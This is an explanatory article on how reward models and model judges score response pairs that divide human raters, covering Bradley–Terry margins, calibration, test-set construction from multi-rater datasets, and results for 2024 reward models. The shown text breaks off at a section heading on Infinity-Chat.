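# How Reward Models and Model Judges Score Response Pairs That Divide Human Raters

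## Comparison pairs, reward margins and model judges

Reward models and model judges score text automatically. Developers use them to train and evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots, because people cannot grade every response such a program produces. Both stand in for human raters, who usually read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. A prompt with two responses is called a comparison pair.

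Raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, and the raters disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A pair is split if raters prefer opposite responses, and agreed if no rater goes against the majority's choice. A reward model or model judge has to score both kinds of pair, and how it should score a split pair depends on what its scores mean.

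### How comparisons become rewards

A reward model is usually a language model to which developers have added a small final layer. The layer returns one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. The standard training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired contests that dates from 1952. The rule gives each item a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the version in common use by writing each strength as the exponential of a reward r:

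P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. The prediction depends only on this margin, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change it. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

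Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with a chosen response C and a rejected response R, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −log σ(r(C) − r(R))

A margin of 0 costs 0.69, a margin of 1.10 costs 0.29, and a margin of 3 costs 0.05.

The Bradley–Terry rule also assumes an explanation for why raters disagree. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each response has a true reward plus random noise, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. Because the noise has the same spread for every response, the model can represent greater disagreement only as a smaller reward margin.

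### What a vote implies about the margin

Suppose four raters compare A with B. The soft label is the fraction who prefer A, and a developer can train on it directly. If q is the soft label and z the margin, the loss becomes

loss = −[q log σ(z) + (1 − q) log(1 − σ(z))]

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin z is σ(z) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = q, or equivalently z = ln(q / (1 − q)). A 2–2 vote gives q = 0.5 and a margin of 0. A 3–1 vote gives q = 0.75 and a margin of ln 3, about 1.10. Training on the four votes as separate examples gives the same average loss, and so the same margin.

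The more common practice is to reduce the votes to a majority label. A 3–1 vote then becomes "A wins", which sets q to 1. The slope is now σ(z) − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so raising the margin always lowers the loss on that pair. A margin of 3 corresponds to a prediction that 95% of raters prefer A, and a margin of 5 to more than 99%. A margin of 3 has a loss of 0.80 against the actual 3–1 vote, which is worse than the 0.69 for a coin-flip prediction.

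In practice, margins stay finite because one set of weights has to fit thousands of pairs, and because developers commonly stop after a single pass through the data. Majority labels still inflate them. If 75% of all raters would favour the longer response on each of a large group of similar pairs, then with one rater per pair the longer response wins 75% of the labels, and the model's margin can settle near 1.10. With a majority vote of five raters per pair, the longer response wins about 90% of the labels and the matching margin is about 2.16, even though the raters' opinions are the same. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the drift of Bradley–Terry predictions towards a probability of 1 as a common failure mode, and adds a penalty term that guarantees an optimum at a finite margin.

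### How the reward trains a policy

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For InstructGPT, an early model whose method others followed, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons from 33,000 prompts and then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts. Later training recipes are longer but still use reward models. For example, the final stage for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, combines problems that a program can check with general preference tuning against reward models.

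A policy trained only to maximise reward would drift towards whatever text scores highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal policy weights each response's starting probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(margin/τ). With τ = 1, a margin of 1.10 triples the odds, and with τ = 0.5 it multiplies them by nine. The trained policy therefore depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign.

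### What a model judge does

To use a language model as a judge, a developer gives it a prompt containing the user's question, the two responses and a description of the task. One influential prompt, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, instructs the judge to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the responses, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. Developers often set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0. This makes the verdict vary less from run to run, but the judge returns the same "A" whether human raters would have preferred that response 4–0 or 3–1.

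Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, contrast the discrete judge, which outputs a decision, with a probabilistic judge, which outputs the chance that a randomly chosen rater would prefer B. A judge can also grade each response separately. The difference between the two grades then resembles a reward margin, but its scale is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the difference by a constant β before applying the logistic function, and fits β separately for each of eight judges. A small β puts every predicted share near one half and a large β turns the same grades into near-certain verdicts, so a two-point gap on a ten-point scale has no fixed meaning until β is fitted.

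### Why a margin of 0 is ambiguous

A 2–2 vote can come from raters who are indifferent or from raters who strongly disagree. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes the test prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which "red" and "green" answer equally well, so raters who must choose between them will choose more or less at random. Zhang and colleagues give an example of strong disagreement, a prompt about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejects physical discipline and the other offers some methods. Raters who split evenly over that pair may each feel strongly. The Bradley–Terry margin is 0 in both cases, so it can't show whether raters were indifferent or divided, and neither can a judge's report of "50%".

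An even split over colours requires nothing from a developer, but an even split over a refusal may call for a written policy or a response that neither group of raters saw. The common training practice discards the information that would distinguish these cases, because it keeps only which response was preferred, not how strongly. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its loss function used a wider margin where raters had scored the two responses further apart, but Meta removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

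Adding a tie outcome does not remove the ambiguity. The plain Bradley–Terry rule has no ties, but Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) proposed extensions that do. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), these models assign a high tie probability when the margin is small. A pair with a margin of 0 would therefore get a high tie probability even if its raters held strong opposite views and none of them declared a tie.

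*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) tested how well models can directly predict opposition between raters, using an index that runs from near 0, where raters take no opposing stances, to near 1, where they are polarised. The models could tell items without opposition from items with a moderate amount, but their predictions for the most polarised items stayed around 0.4. Such items were rare in the training data, and some of the polarisation may have come from the raters' own beliefs and experience, which are not in the text of an item.

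### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A scorer is calibrated when its predicted preference probabilities match the observed shares of raters. Among all pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, for example, an average of 70% of raters prefer that response. Calibration has to be measured against these shares, but many published figures use the majority's choice instead. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with a dataset in which 100 people had labelled the logical relation between two sentences. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured here against the majority label. An "oracle" that reported the human shares exactly had an error of 0.25, worse than an ordinary classifier's 0.14. The oracle looked underconfident because it always chose the majority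 label, and so was always counted as correct, while its confidence was only the share of people who chose that label.

Calibration to the shares avoids that problem, but a calibrated scorer can still fail to distinguish split pairs from the rest. Suppose raters divide 90/10 on half the pairs in a test set and 50/50 on the other half, and A is the favoured response in every 90/10 pair. A scorer that predicts 0.7 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, since the average share is 70%, and it picks the majority's choice on every 90/10 pair. But ranking pairs by how close their predictions are to 0.5 would give an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random split pair above a random pair that is not split) of 0.5, the same as guessing.

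Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this error the grouping loss. In their medical example, a calibrated classifier gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, although everyone in one subgroup has the disease and only 20% of another does. In the rater example, the constant prediction of 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 against a single rater's vote. Reporting the true shares would reduce this to 0.17, the lowest any scorer can achieve because individual votes vary. The difference of 0.04 is the grouping loss, which a calibration check does not measure.

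Temperature scaling, the usual fix for a miscalibrated scorer, does not solve this problem. It multiplies every margin by the same constant, so the order of pairs by margin size stays the same, and so does the AUROC of a detector based on margin size. Baan and colleagues found a similar limit in their classifier, where temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance between predicted and human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. Anyone who tests a scorer on split pairs needs a calibration figure and a separate measure of whether the scorer distinguishes those pairs from others.

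### Three standards for a split pair

When human raters disagree about a pair, researchers variously expect a scorer to predict the majority preference, output the share of raters who prefer each response, or mark the pair as a tie.

The usual accuracy test checks whether a model predicts the majority's choice. This test is best justified when one response really is better and the dissenting raters are mistaken. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that if raters err independently and each is right more often than not, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right, so the vote share understates the probability that the majority is correct. For example, five independent raters who are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. The same arithmetic inflated the margin for longer responses above, where the question was one of taste, but it is valid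 for questions of fact. The paper adds that the argument holds only in some domains. In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined, factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements, which leaves limited room to explain them as simple error.

Stating the share suits those cases better. Li and colleagues want a judge to distinguish between a 50/50 question, an 80/20 preference and a certainty. Their formal argument uses scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. On an 80/20 pair, a report of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16, while a flat verdict for the majority's choice has 0.20. The flat verdict has the higher expected error on every pair where raters differ. A scorer that matches the share on every pair is also calibrated, although the constant 0.7 shows that the reverse does not hold. Halpern, Procaccia and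 colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose replacing the single reward with a set of reward functions, so that the proportion of functions favouring a response equals the proportion of raters who do. They object that one reward blurs conflicting views into a single compromise, which policy training then pushes further towards the majority. They acknowledge that infinitely many different populations of raters could have produced the same shares, so even a perfect match does not identify the actual population.

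The argument for declaring a tie is that it is fairer to the models under test. Zhang and colleagues hold that an ideal evaluator would call a tie wherever preferences are likely to diverge. A developer may want its model to ask for clarification when a prompt is vague, or to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal, and a judge that always names a winner can penalise that policy on pairs where raters themselves disagree. For reward models, they accept either equal rewards or a smaller advantage for the preferred response, and the smaller advantage comes close to stating the share of raters who prefer it. *RewardBench 2* applies a related idea to questions with several correct answers. Its "Ties" prompts test whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Declaring ties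 has the drawback of hiding real leanings among raters, because a 3–1 vote and a 2–2 vote get the same verdict. Someone also has to choose the margin below which a difference counts as a tie.

The same score can be good by one standard and bad by another. For a pair on which four raters voted 3–1, the table shows how three possible margins in favour of the majority's choice would rate under each standard.

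| Reward margin | Predicted share | Predict the majority | State the share (75%) | Declare a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Fails, no winner | 25 points too low | Passes |
| 1.10 | 75% | Passes | Exact | Passes only if the tie threshold is above 1.10 |
| 3 | 95% | Passes | 20 points too high | Fails under any threshold below 3 |

A confident margin thus fails two of the standards but can still count as fully accurate, so reward models can be overconfident, as Zhang and colleagues found, and still get respectable benchmark scores. On a 2–2 pair, a margin of 3 overstates raters' preference for one response by 45 percentage points, but an accuracy test must leave the pair out because it has no correct winner.

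## Building a test set of pairs that split raters

All three standards compare a scorer with human votes, so a test set needs pairs that several people voted on, with every vote recorded. Few public datasets qualify. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined four datasets to see whether the choice of raters changes a pair's label, but could use only two. PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values, assigns each conversation to one participant, so no two people rate the same pair. The standard release of HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, contains combined scores without rater identities.

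Building the test set involves keeping the individual votes, setting the thresholds for a split, sorting the pairs into strata, and checking why the raters disagreed. The number of raters per pair limits how much anyone can trust the result.

### Keep the individual votes

Developers who collect training data usually filter it for agreement between raters. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. Three people scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart. The team kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Across all stages, the team and its vendor excluded about half of the annotations.

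In Wang and colleagues' example, five scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 are reduced to 0, 0 and 0. The same rule would reduce scores of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 to 4, 4 and 4, making a 3–2 split look like complete agreement.

Filtering also changes the agreement statistics. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and its quadratic-weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In HelpSteer2, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and removed outlying votes and unreliable raters, and to 0.791 after it dropped the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences implied by the scores in the full set of about 12,000 annotated pairs. Filtering doesn't explain the whole gap, because scores and preferences are different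 quantities, but a high published kappa can result from filtering as much as from agreement among raters.

Newer data has the same problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 40,000 pairs with three to five raters each and reports a kappa of 0.89. It leaves out pairs on which the three closest votes still differed widely, partly because such tasks might be "overly subjective". NVIDIA publishes up to three individual votes per pair, each with a short written reason. The reasons are useful for studying preferences, but the votes cannot show how often raters split, because the filter removed many of the dissenters.

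### What the available datasets contain

The table lists the datasets that researchers most often use, or could use, for this kind of test.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Source of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | Two crowdworkers and two screened experts |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations | About 12,000 | 3–5 | About 1,000 US crowdworkers |
| Infinity-Chat | 500 | 25 | Human raters |
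| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 on average | Human raters comparing summaries |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | Reward models |

MultiPref has 5,323 prompts, and its raters compared the two responses directly. They could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. The raters' kappa is 0.268. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters, while *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 227, so each person judged roughly 200 pairs. *ResponseRank* also found that 26% of the votes were ties, after it removed pairs with very long texts. How those ties are counted can change the reported level of agreement. Halpern and colleagues report that the average majority on a MultiPref pair has 63% of the votes, but four raters who voted at random without ties would produce an average majority of 69%. The preference shares that Halpern and colleagues use are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests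 that they kept tied votes in the denominator.

In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers rate each pair. Jha found 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of these, the experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners. This is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than it seems, because even if all four raters were interchangeable, about a third of 2–2 votes would set the experts against the crowdworkers. A tester should therefore check whether such splits make up more than a third of all 2–2 votes before concluding that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

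Infinity-Chat, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), has far more votes per pair. It covers 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, with ten response pairs per prompt and 25 votes on each pair, for a total of 12,500 votes. Twenty-five votes give a good estimate of how divided raters are on a pair. But the 500 pairs share 50 prompts, all chosen because they have many good answers, so the dataset cannot be used to estimate how common splits are in ordinary use.

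*PersonalLLM* (2024) often appears beside these datasets, but it contains no human votes. It simulates users by giving different weights to the scores of ten reward models. Halpern and colleagues use it as a large synthetic set and label its annotations "model-based scores". Testing a reward model on it would mean comparing that model with ten others of the same kind, which may share its errors.

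A tester who collects new votes also has to choose responses that take different sides, because raters can't reveal a disagreement if both responses take the same one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, although many people in their five-country survey preferred such responses. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. The researchers used this method for the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 sets of responses with at least ten raters each. The method is good for finding splits, but it makes them more common than among ordinary responses, so it should not be used to estimate their frequency.

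### Fix the thresholds and sort the pairs

Zhang and colleagues sort pairs into four groups, which the later comparisons of reward margins and judge verdicts also use. They call pairs that split raters "diverging preferences". The examples in the table are for four raters.

| Stratum | Rule | Example votes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | No rater rejects the majority's choice | A significantly better (2), A slightly better, tie |
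| Agreed tie | Most raters call a tie | Tie (3), A slightly better |
| Split, all | Raters prefer opposite responses, and the votes are not all ties or slight preferences | A significantly better, A slightly better (2), B slightly better |
| Split, substantial | Some raters significantly prefer A and others significantly prefer B | A significantly better (2), B significantly better, tie |

The third stratum includes 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The fourth, a subset of the third, includes 11% and 15%. About a quarter of the splits in MultiPref are therefore substantial, compared with more than half in HelpSteer2. The two datasets measure preference strength in different ways, which may explain part of this gap. MultiPref raters stated the strength of their preferences. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's and counted a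 difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant.

The rules don't place every pair in exactly one stratum. A pair with two slight votes for A, one slight vote for B and one tie fits none of the four. With five raters, a pair with three ties and one strong vote for each response fits both the agreed ties and the splits. The tester has to decide in advance where such pairs go.

These decisions can greatly change the result. Jha counted how often experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners across all of MultiPref, and the share ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs depending on the rule for breaking ties within each group. Jha wrote the decision rules into a dated plan before each run, which prevents a tester from choosing the rule that gives the most striking result.

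Strength labels also depend on who collected them. In HelpSteer3, raters hired through one vendor mostly chose "better", while those hired through another clustered around "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the second group had easier prompts. A threshold based on "significantly better" could therefore select different pairs depending on the vendor.

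Datasets with many raters allow a continuous measure instead of strata. Jiang and colleagues use this one:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half of the ties) / all votes

The measure is 0 when everyone prefers the same response and 0.5 when the votes divide evenly. It is also 0.5 when all 25 raters call a tie, so complete indifference gets the same value as a 12–12 vote with one tie. It is safer to record both the share of ties for each pair and the division among raters who chose a side.

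Finally, each stratum needs enough pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. If each sample has the same mix as its full dataset, only about 55 of the MultiPref pairs and 75 of the HelpSteer2 pairs are substantial splits. A percentage measured on 55 pairs has a 95% margin of error of up to 13 points. Cutting the margin to 5 points requires nearly 400 substantial splits, or about 3,500 pairs in total at MultiPref's rate.

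### Check why the raters disagreed

A split can come from a difference in taste, an ambiguous prompt or a factual error that some raters missed. Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The table gives the share of split pairs with each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
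|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Some of the differences come from the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to test how models respond to harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 takes most of its prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users shared. A test set built only from HelpSteer2 would therefore include almost no disputes over how to refuse.

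To check the list, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new split pairs from each dataset. Cohen's kappa, counting only exact matches between two people's sets of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that here also counted partial overlap, was 0.68 and 0.62. Agreement was moderate, so the broad pattern is probably reliable, but small differences in how often the causes occur are not. With 100 pairs, a frequency of 38% has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

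Errors played a part in only 14% of MultiPref splits and 24% of HelpSteer2 splits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a split is noise around one right answer. Zhang and colleagues also note that raters may see the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

Some evidence points the other way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned stylistic factors, while 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those HelpSteer2 measures. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because HelpSteer2 measures verbosity and complexity, so a complaint about length may not have counted as stylistic. The reasons also covered preferences in general, not only splits, and raters were instructed to focus on substance.

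Some of the disagreement is noise, though. Part of the gain in HelpSteer2's kappa came after the team explained how its guidelines applied to unclear cases, which suggests that some raters had misread the task. Raters can also contradict themselves. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found that 11 of the 19 raters in a chatbot safety study had disagreed with their own earlier answers at least ten times. A tester can measure this inconsistency by showing each rater a few pairs twice.

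A tester should report results for splits that involve errors separately from the rest, because questions of fact and questions of taste call for different standards.

### Four votes often give the wrong stratum

Even perfect labels for the causes would not fix the sampling problem. Suppose a share s of all possible raters prefers A, nobody calls a tie, and n raters vote independently. The chance that exactly k of them choose A is

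P(k) = C(n, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. With four raters, the formula gives these results:

| True division | Looks unanimous | Looks like 3–1 | Looks like 2–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 80/20 | 41.1% | 43.5% | 15.4% |
| 90/10 | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With four raters per pair, one in eight pairs with a true 50/50 preference gets a unanimous vote, and about 15% of pairs with a true 80/20 preference get a 2–2 vote. The strata therefore mix pairs with different true preferences. If half of a dataset were 50/50 pairs and the other half 80/20 pairs, 29% of the 2–2 votes would come from the 80/20 pairs.

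The problem also affects estimates of how common splits are. If every pair in a dataset had a true division of 90/10, four raters would still give opposite votes on 34% of the pairs. MultiPref's 39% is not directly comparable, because it allows ties and leaves out splits in which all the preferences were slight. Still, it does not mean that the public is closely divided on 39% of pairs.

Sampling error also limits the score that a perfect detector could get. Suppose that raters in general divide 50/50 on half of the pairs in a test set and 90/10 on the other half, and that a pair is labeled as split if its four raters are not unanimous. A detector given the true division of every pair would reach an AUROC of only 0.78, because many of the labels would be wrong. With 25 raters, and a rule that calls a pair split if the larger side has at most two thirds of the votes, the same detector would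 reach 0.95. An AUROC measured with four raters per pair should therefore be compared with a ceiling well below 1.

Squared error has a similar limit. Halpern and colleagues prove that the measured squared error between predicted and observed shares equals the true error plus a constant that depends on the number of raters, n. For one pair, the constant is s(1 − s)/n. On a 50/50 pair with four raters it is 0.0625, so even a scorer that states the exact share appears to be about 25 points off. With 25 raters it falls to 0.01. A tester can correct for this by subtracting v(1 − v)/(n − 1), an unbiased estimate of the constant, where v is the observed share for A.

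### How many raters a test needs

The number of raters each pair needs depends on what the test has to show. Checking calibration takes few raters per pair. The average vote over many pairs is accurate even with one rater each, so the budget is better spent on more pairs.

Labelling individual pairs as split takes many more ratings. The next table shows how often the two-thirds rule misses a true 50/50 pair and how often it wrongly labels a true 80/20 pair as split.

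| Raters per pair | 50/50 pairs missed | 80/20 pairs labelled as split |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.5% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 12.0% |
| 25 | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

About 25 raters per pair is a reasonable minimum for this purpose. With four or five, a tester can still compare a scorer's average behaviour on two strata, but mislabelled pairs will make the difference look smaller than it is.

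There is little direct evidence to check this arithmetic against. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) had to fit statistical models and simulate votes, because no existing dataset had enough ratings per item for its experiments. In machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) cites a 2015 result that scores need at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with the true quality. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, a large pool of raters judged the safety of 990 conversations, and about a quarter of the conversations got similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. According to the study, three to five raters per conversation could easily have missed these near-even splits.

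A small test set needs a manageable number of votes. MultiPref's total of 41,844 votes would be enough for 25 votes on each of about 1,670 pairs, and 400 pairs would need 10,000. To find enough split pairs, a tester can collect four votes on each pair in a large set, select the pairs with opposite votes, and then collect 25 new votes on each of those. The final label should use only the new votes, because the tester chose the pair for its first four votes and including them would make it look more divided than it is.

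## Measuring how strongly reward models favour one response in a split pair

Testers can use a test set that keeps every vote to measure how far apart a reward model scores two responses that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues published the main experiment on this in July 2025, using reward models from 2024. They concluded that reward models score split pairs much as they score pairs on which raters agree. But in the model with the clearest figures, the score gaps on split pairs fall between those on pairs that raters agreed were tied and those on pairs where raters agreed which response was better.

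### From two rewards to a probability

The tester scores both responses in a pair with the reward model and subtracts B's score from A's to get the margin z. For a Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function σ(z) gives the predicted share of raters who prefer A. A regression reward model learns to predict the rating people gave each response, for example on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its margin is a difference in rating points, so applying σ to it does not give a share of raters.

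The tester then averages the results within each stratum and compares the strata. The test pairs must not overlap with the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested two large public reward models only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

The result also depends on which response's probability the tester records. Zhang and colleagues record the probability that a model gives to the response it assigned the higher reward, which can never be below 0.5. A tester could instead record the probability that the model gives to the response most raters chose. The table shows both measures for four invented pairs.

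| Votes for A and B | Margin z | Probability of the model's own choice | Probability of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4–0 | −0.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 2–2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | No majority |
| 2–2 | −0.8 | 0.69 | No majority |

The model's average probability for its own choice is 0.75 on both the agreed pairs and the split pairs. But the model got one of the agreed pairs wrong, and its average probability for the majority's choice across the agreed pairs is only 0.56. Averaging the probability of the model's own choice counts a confident mistake as a strong preference, so the two groups can look alike because the model makes errors on the agreed pairs.

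The measure also makes noise look like a strong preference. If a model gave evenly split pairs margins of +1 and −1 at random, its average prediction for response A would be 0.50, which looks ideal, but its average for the response it favoured would be 0.73. The 0.73 figure is the relevant one for training, because the policy moves towards whichever response the reward model favours on each pair, and opposite errors on different pairs do not cancel. For pairs on which raters agree, a tester should report both measures.

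Even a reward model that predicts rater preferences accurately may show only a small gap between unanimous pairs and the rest. Suppose that raters in general divide 50/50 on half of the pairs and 80/20 on the other half, and that four raters vote on each pair without ties. A model that predicted the true share on every pair would average 0.73 on the unanimous pairs and 0.62 on the others. The gap is only 11 points because four votes put many pairs in the wrong stratum. A small gap between strata is therefore weak evidence against a reward model unless the tester knows how large the gap should be.

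### What the 2024 reward models did

Zhang and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, with separate models for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The two public models were Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a Bradley–Terry model, and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which was trained with a combination of the Bradley–Terry and regression methods. The table gives the average results on agreed pairs as a baseline for judging the size of a margin on a split pair.

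| Reward model | Test pairs | Training labels | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | MultiPref | Majority label | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | MultiPref | Every rater's label | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | HelpSteer2 | Majority label | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | HelpSteer2 | Every rater's label | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Regression, 8B | HelpSteer2 | Aggregated ratings | 1.57 points | 0.86 points |
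| Regression, 8B | HelpSteer2 | Every rater's rating | 0.68 points | 0.34 points |
| Skywork, 27B | MultiPref | As released | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron, 70B | MultiPref | As released | 7.33 reward units | 3.48 reward units |

Every model gave agreed ties smaller margins than agreed preferences, so margin size carries some information about raters, but the margins on ties are still too large. On pairs that most raters called a tie, Skywork gave its own choice an average probability of 0.76, while a model that matched the raters would stay close to 0.5. Nemotron's margin of 3.48 would correspond to 97% of raters preferring its choice if the logistic function applied to its scale.

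Zhang and colleagues report that reward models give split pairs margins similar to those for pairs on which raters agree, even when the models were trained on every rater's label. A ranking test supports this finding, since margin size separated split pairs from the rest slightly worse than guessing would.

The regression model trained on aggregated ratings favoured one response less strongly in split pairs than in agreed preferences, but more strongly than in agreed ties. Its average margin was 0.86 points on agreed ties and 1.57 on agreed preferences. All split pairs averaged 1.22, about halfway between the two. Substantial splits, where each response had raters who significantly preferred it, averaged 1.34, about two thirds of the way from ties to preferences. The averages for all split pairs and substantial splits were 78% and 85% of the margin on agreed preferences.

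The margin was larger on the substantial splits (1.34 against 1.22), which is the wrong direction if margins should shrink as opposition grows. The difference may be chance, because the HelpSteer2 test set probably holds only about 75 such pairs. If margins have a standard deviation of about one point across pairs, an average over 75 pairs has a standard error of 0.12, which is as large as the difference.

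A regression model can also be right to give a split pair a sizeable margin. Suppose three raters give response A scores of 5, 5 and 1, and response B scores of 2, 3 and 4. Two raters strongly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, so the pair is a substantial split, but A's mean score is still 0.67 points higher. A model that predicted mean ratings perfectly would return a margin of 0.67. A fair test of a regression model compares its margins in each stratum with the differences between the responses' mean human scores, which a tester can calculate from the individual ratings.

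### What changes when the model sees every vote

Training on every rater's label lowered the margins. On MultiPref's agreed preferences, the average probability fell from 0.79 to 0.67, roughly a drop in the margin from 1.3 to 0.7. On HelpSteer2 it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. A smaller effect makes sense there because HelpSteer2's raters agreed more often, so keeping only the majority label discards less information.

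Margins fell even on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, because a reward model fits many similar pairs at once. A pair that happened to get a 4–0 vote resembles others that got 3–1 or 2–2, so its margin moves with theirs.

The extra votes mostly rescaled the margins. In the regression models, they cut the average margin by 57% on pairs where raters agreed on a preference and by 60% on pairs where raters agreed on a tie. Like temperature scaling, this makes a model less overconfident but barely changes the order of the pairs.

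A rough calibration check supports the same conclusion. If a Bradley–Terry model is calibrated, the average probability it gives its preferred responses should equal the share of individual votes for those responses. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that this share was 66.3% for the majority-label model and 64.8% for the model trained on every vote. The majority-label model averaged 0.66 on agreed ties and 0.79 on agreed preferences, so its overall average must exceed 66.3% unless split pairs got smaller margins than ties. The other model averaged 0.58 and 0.67, a range that contains its 64.8%, so its overall confidence may be about right even though it fails to tell split pairs from agreed ones. The result of this check depends on how the accuracy test counted votes for a tie.

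### The Infinity-Chat test

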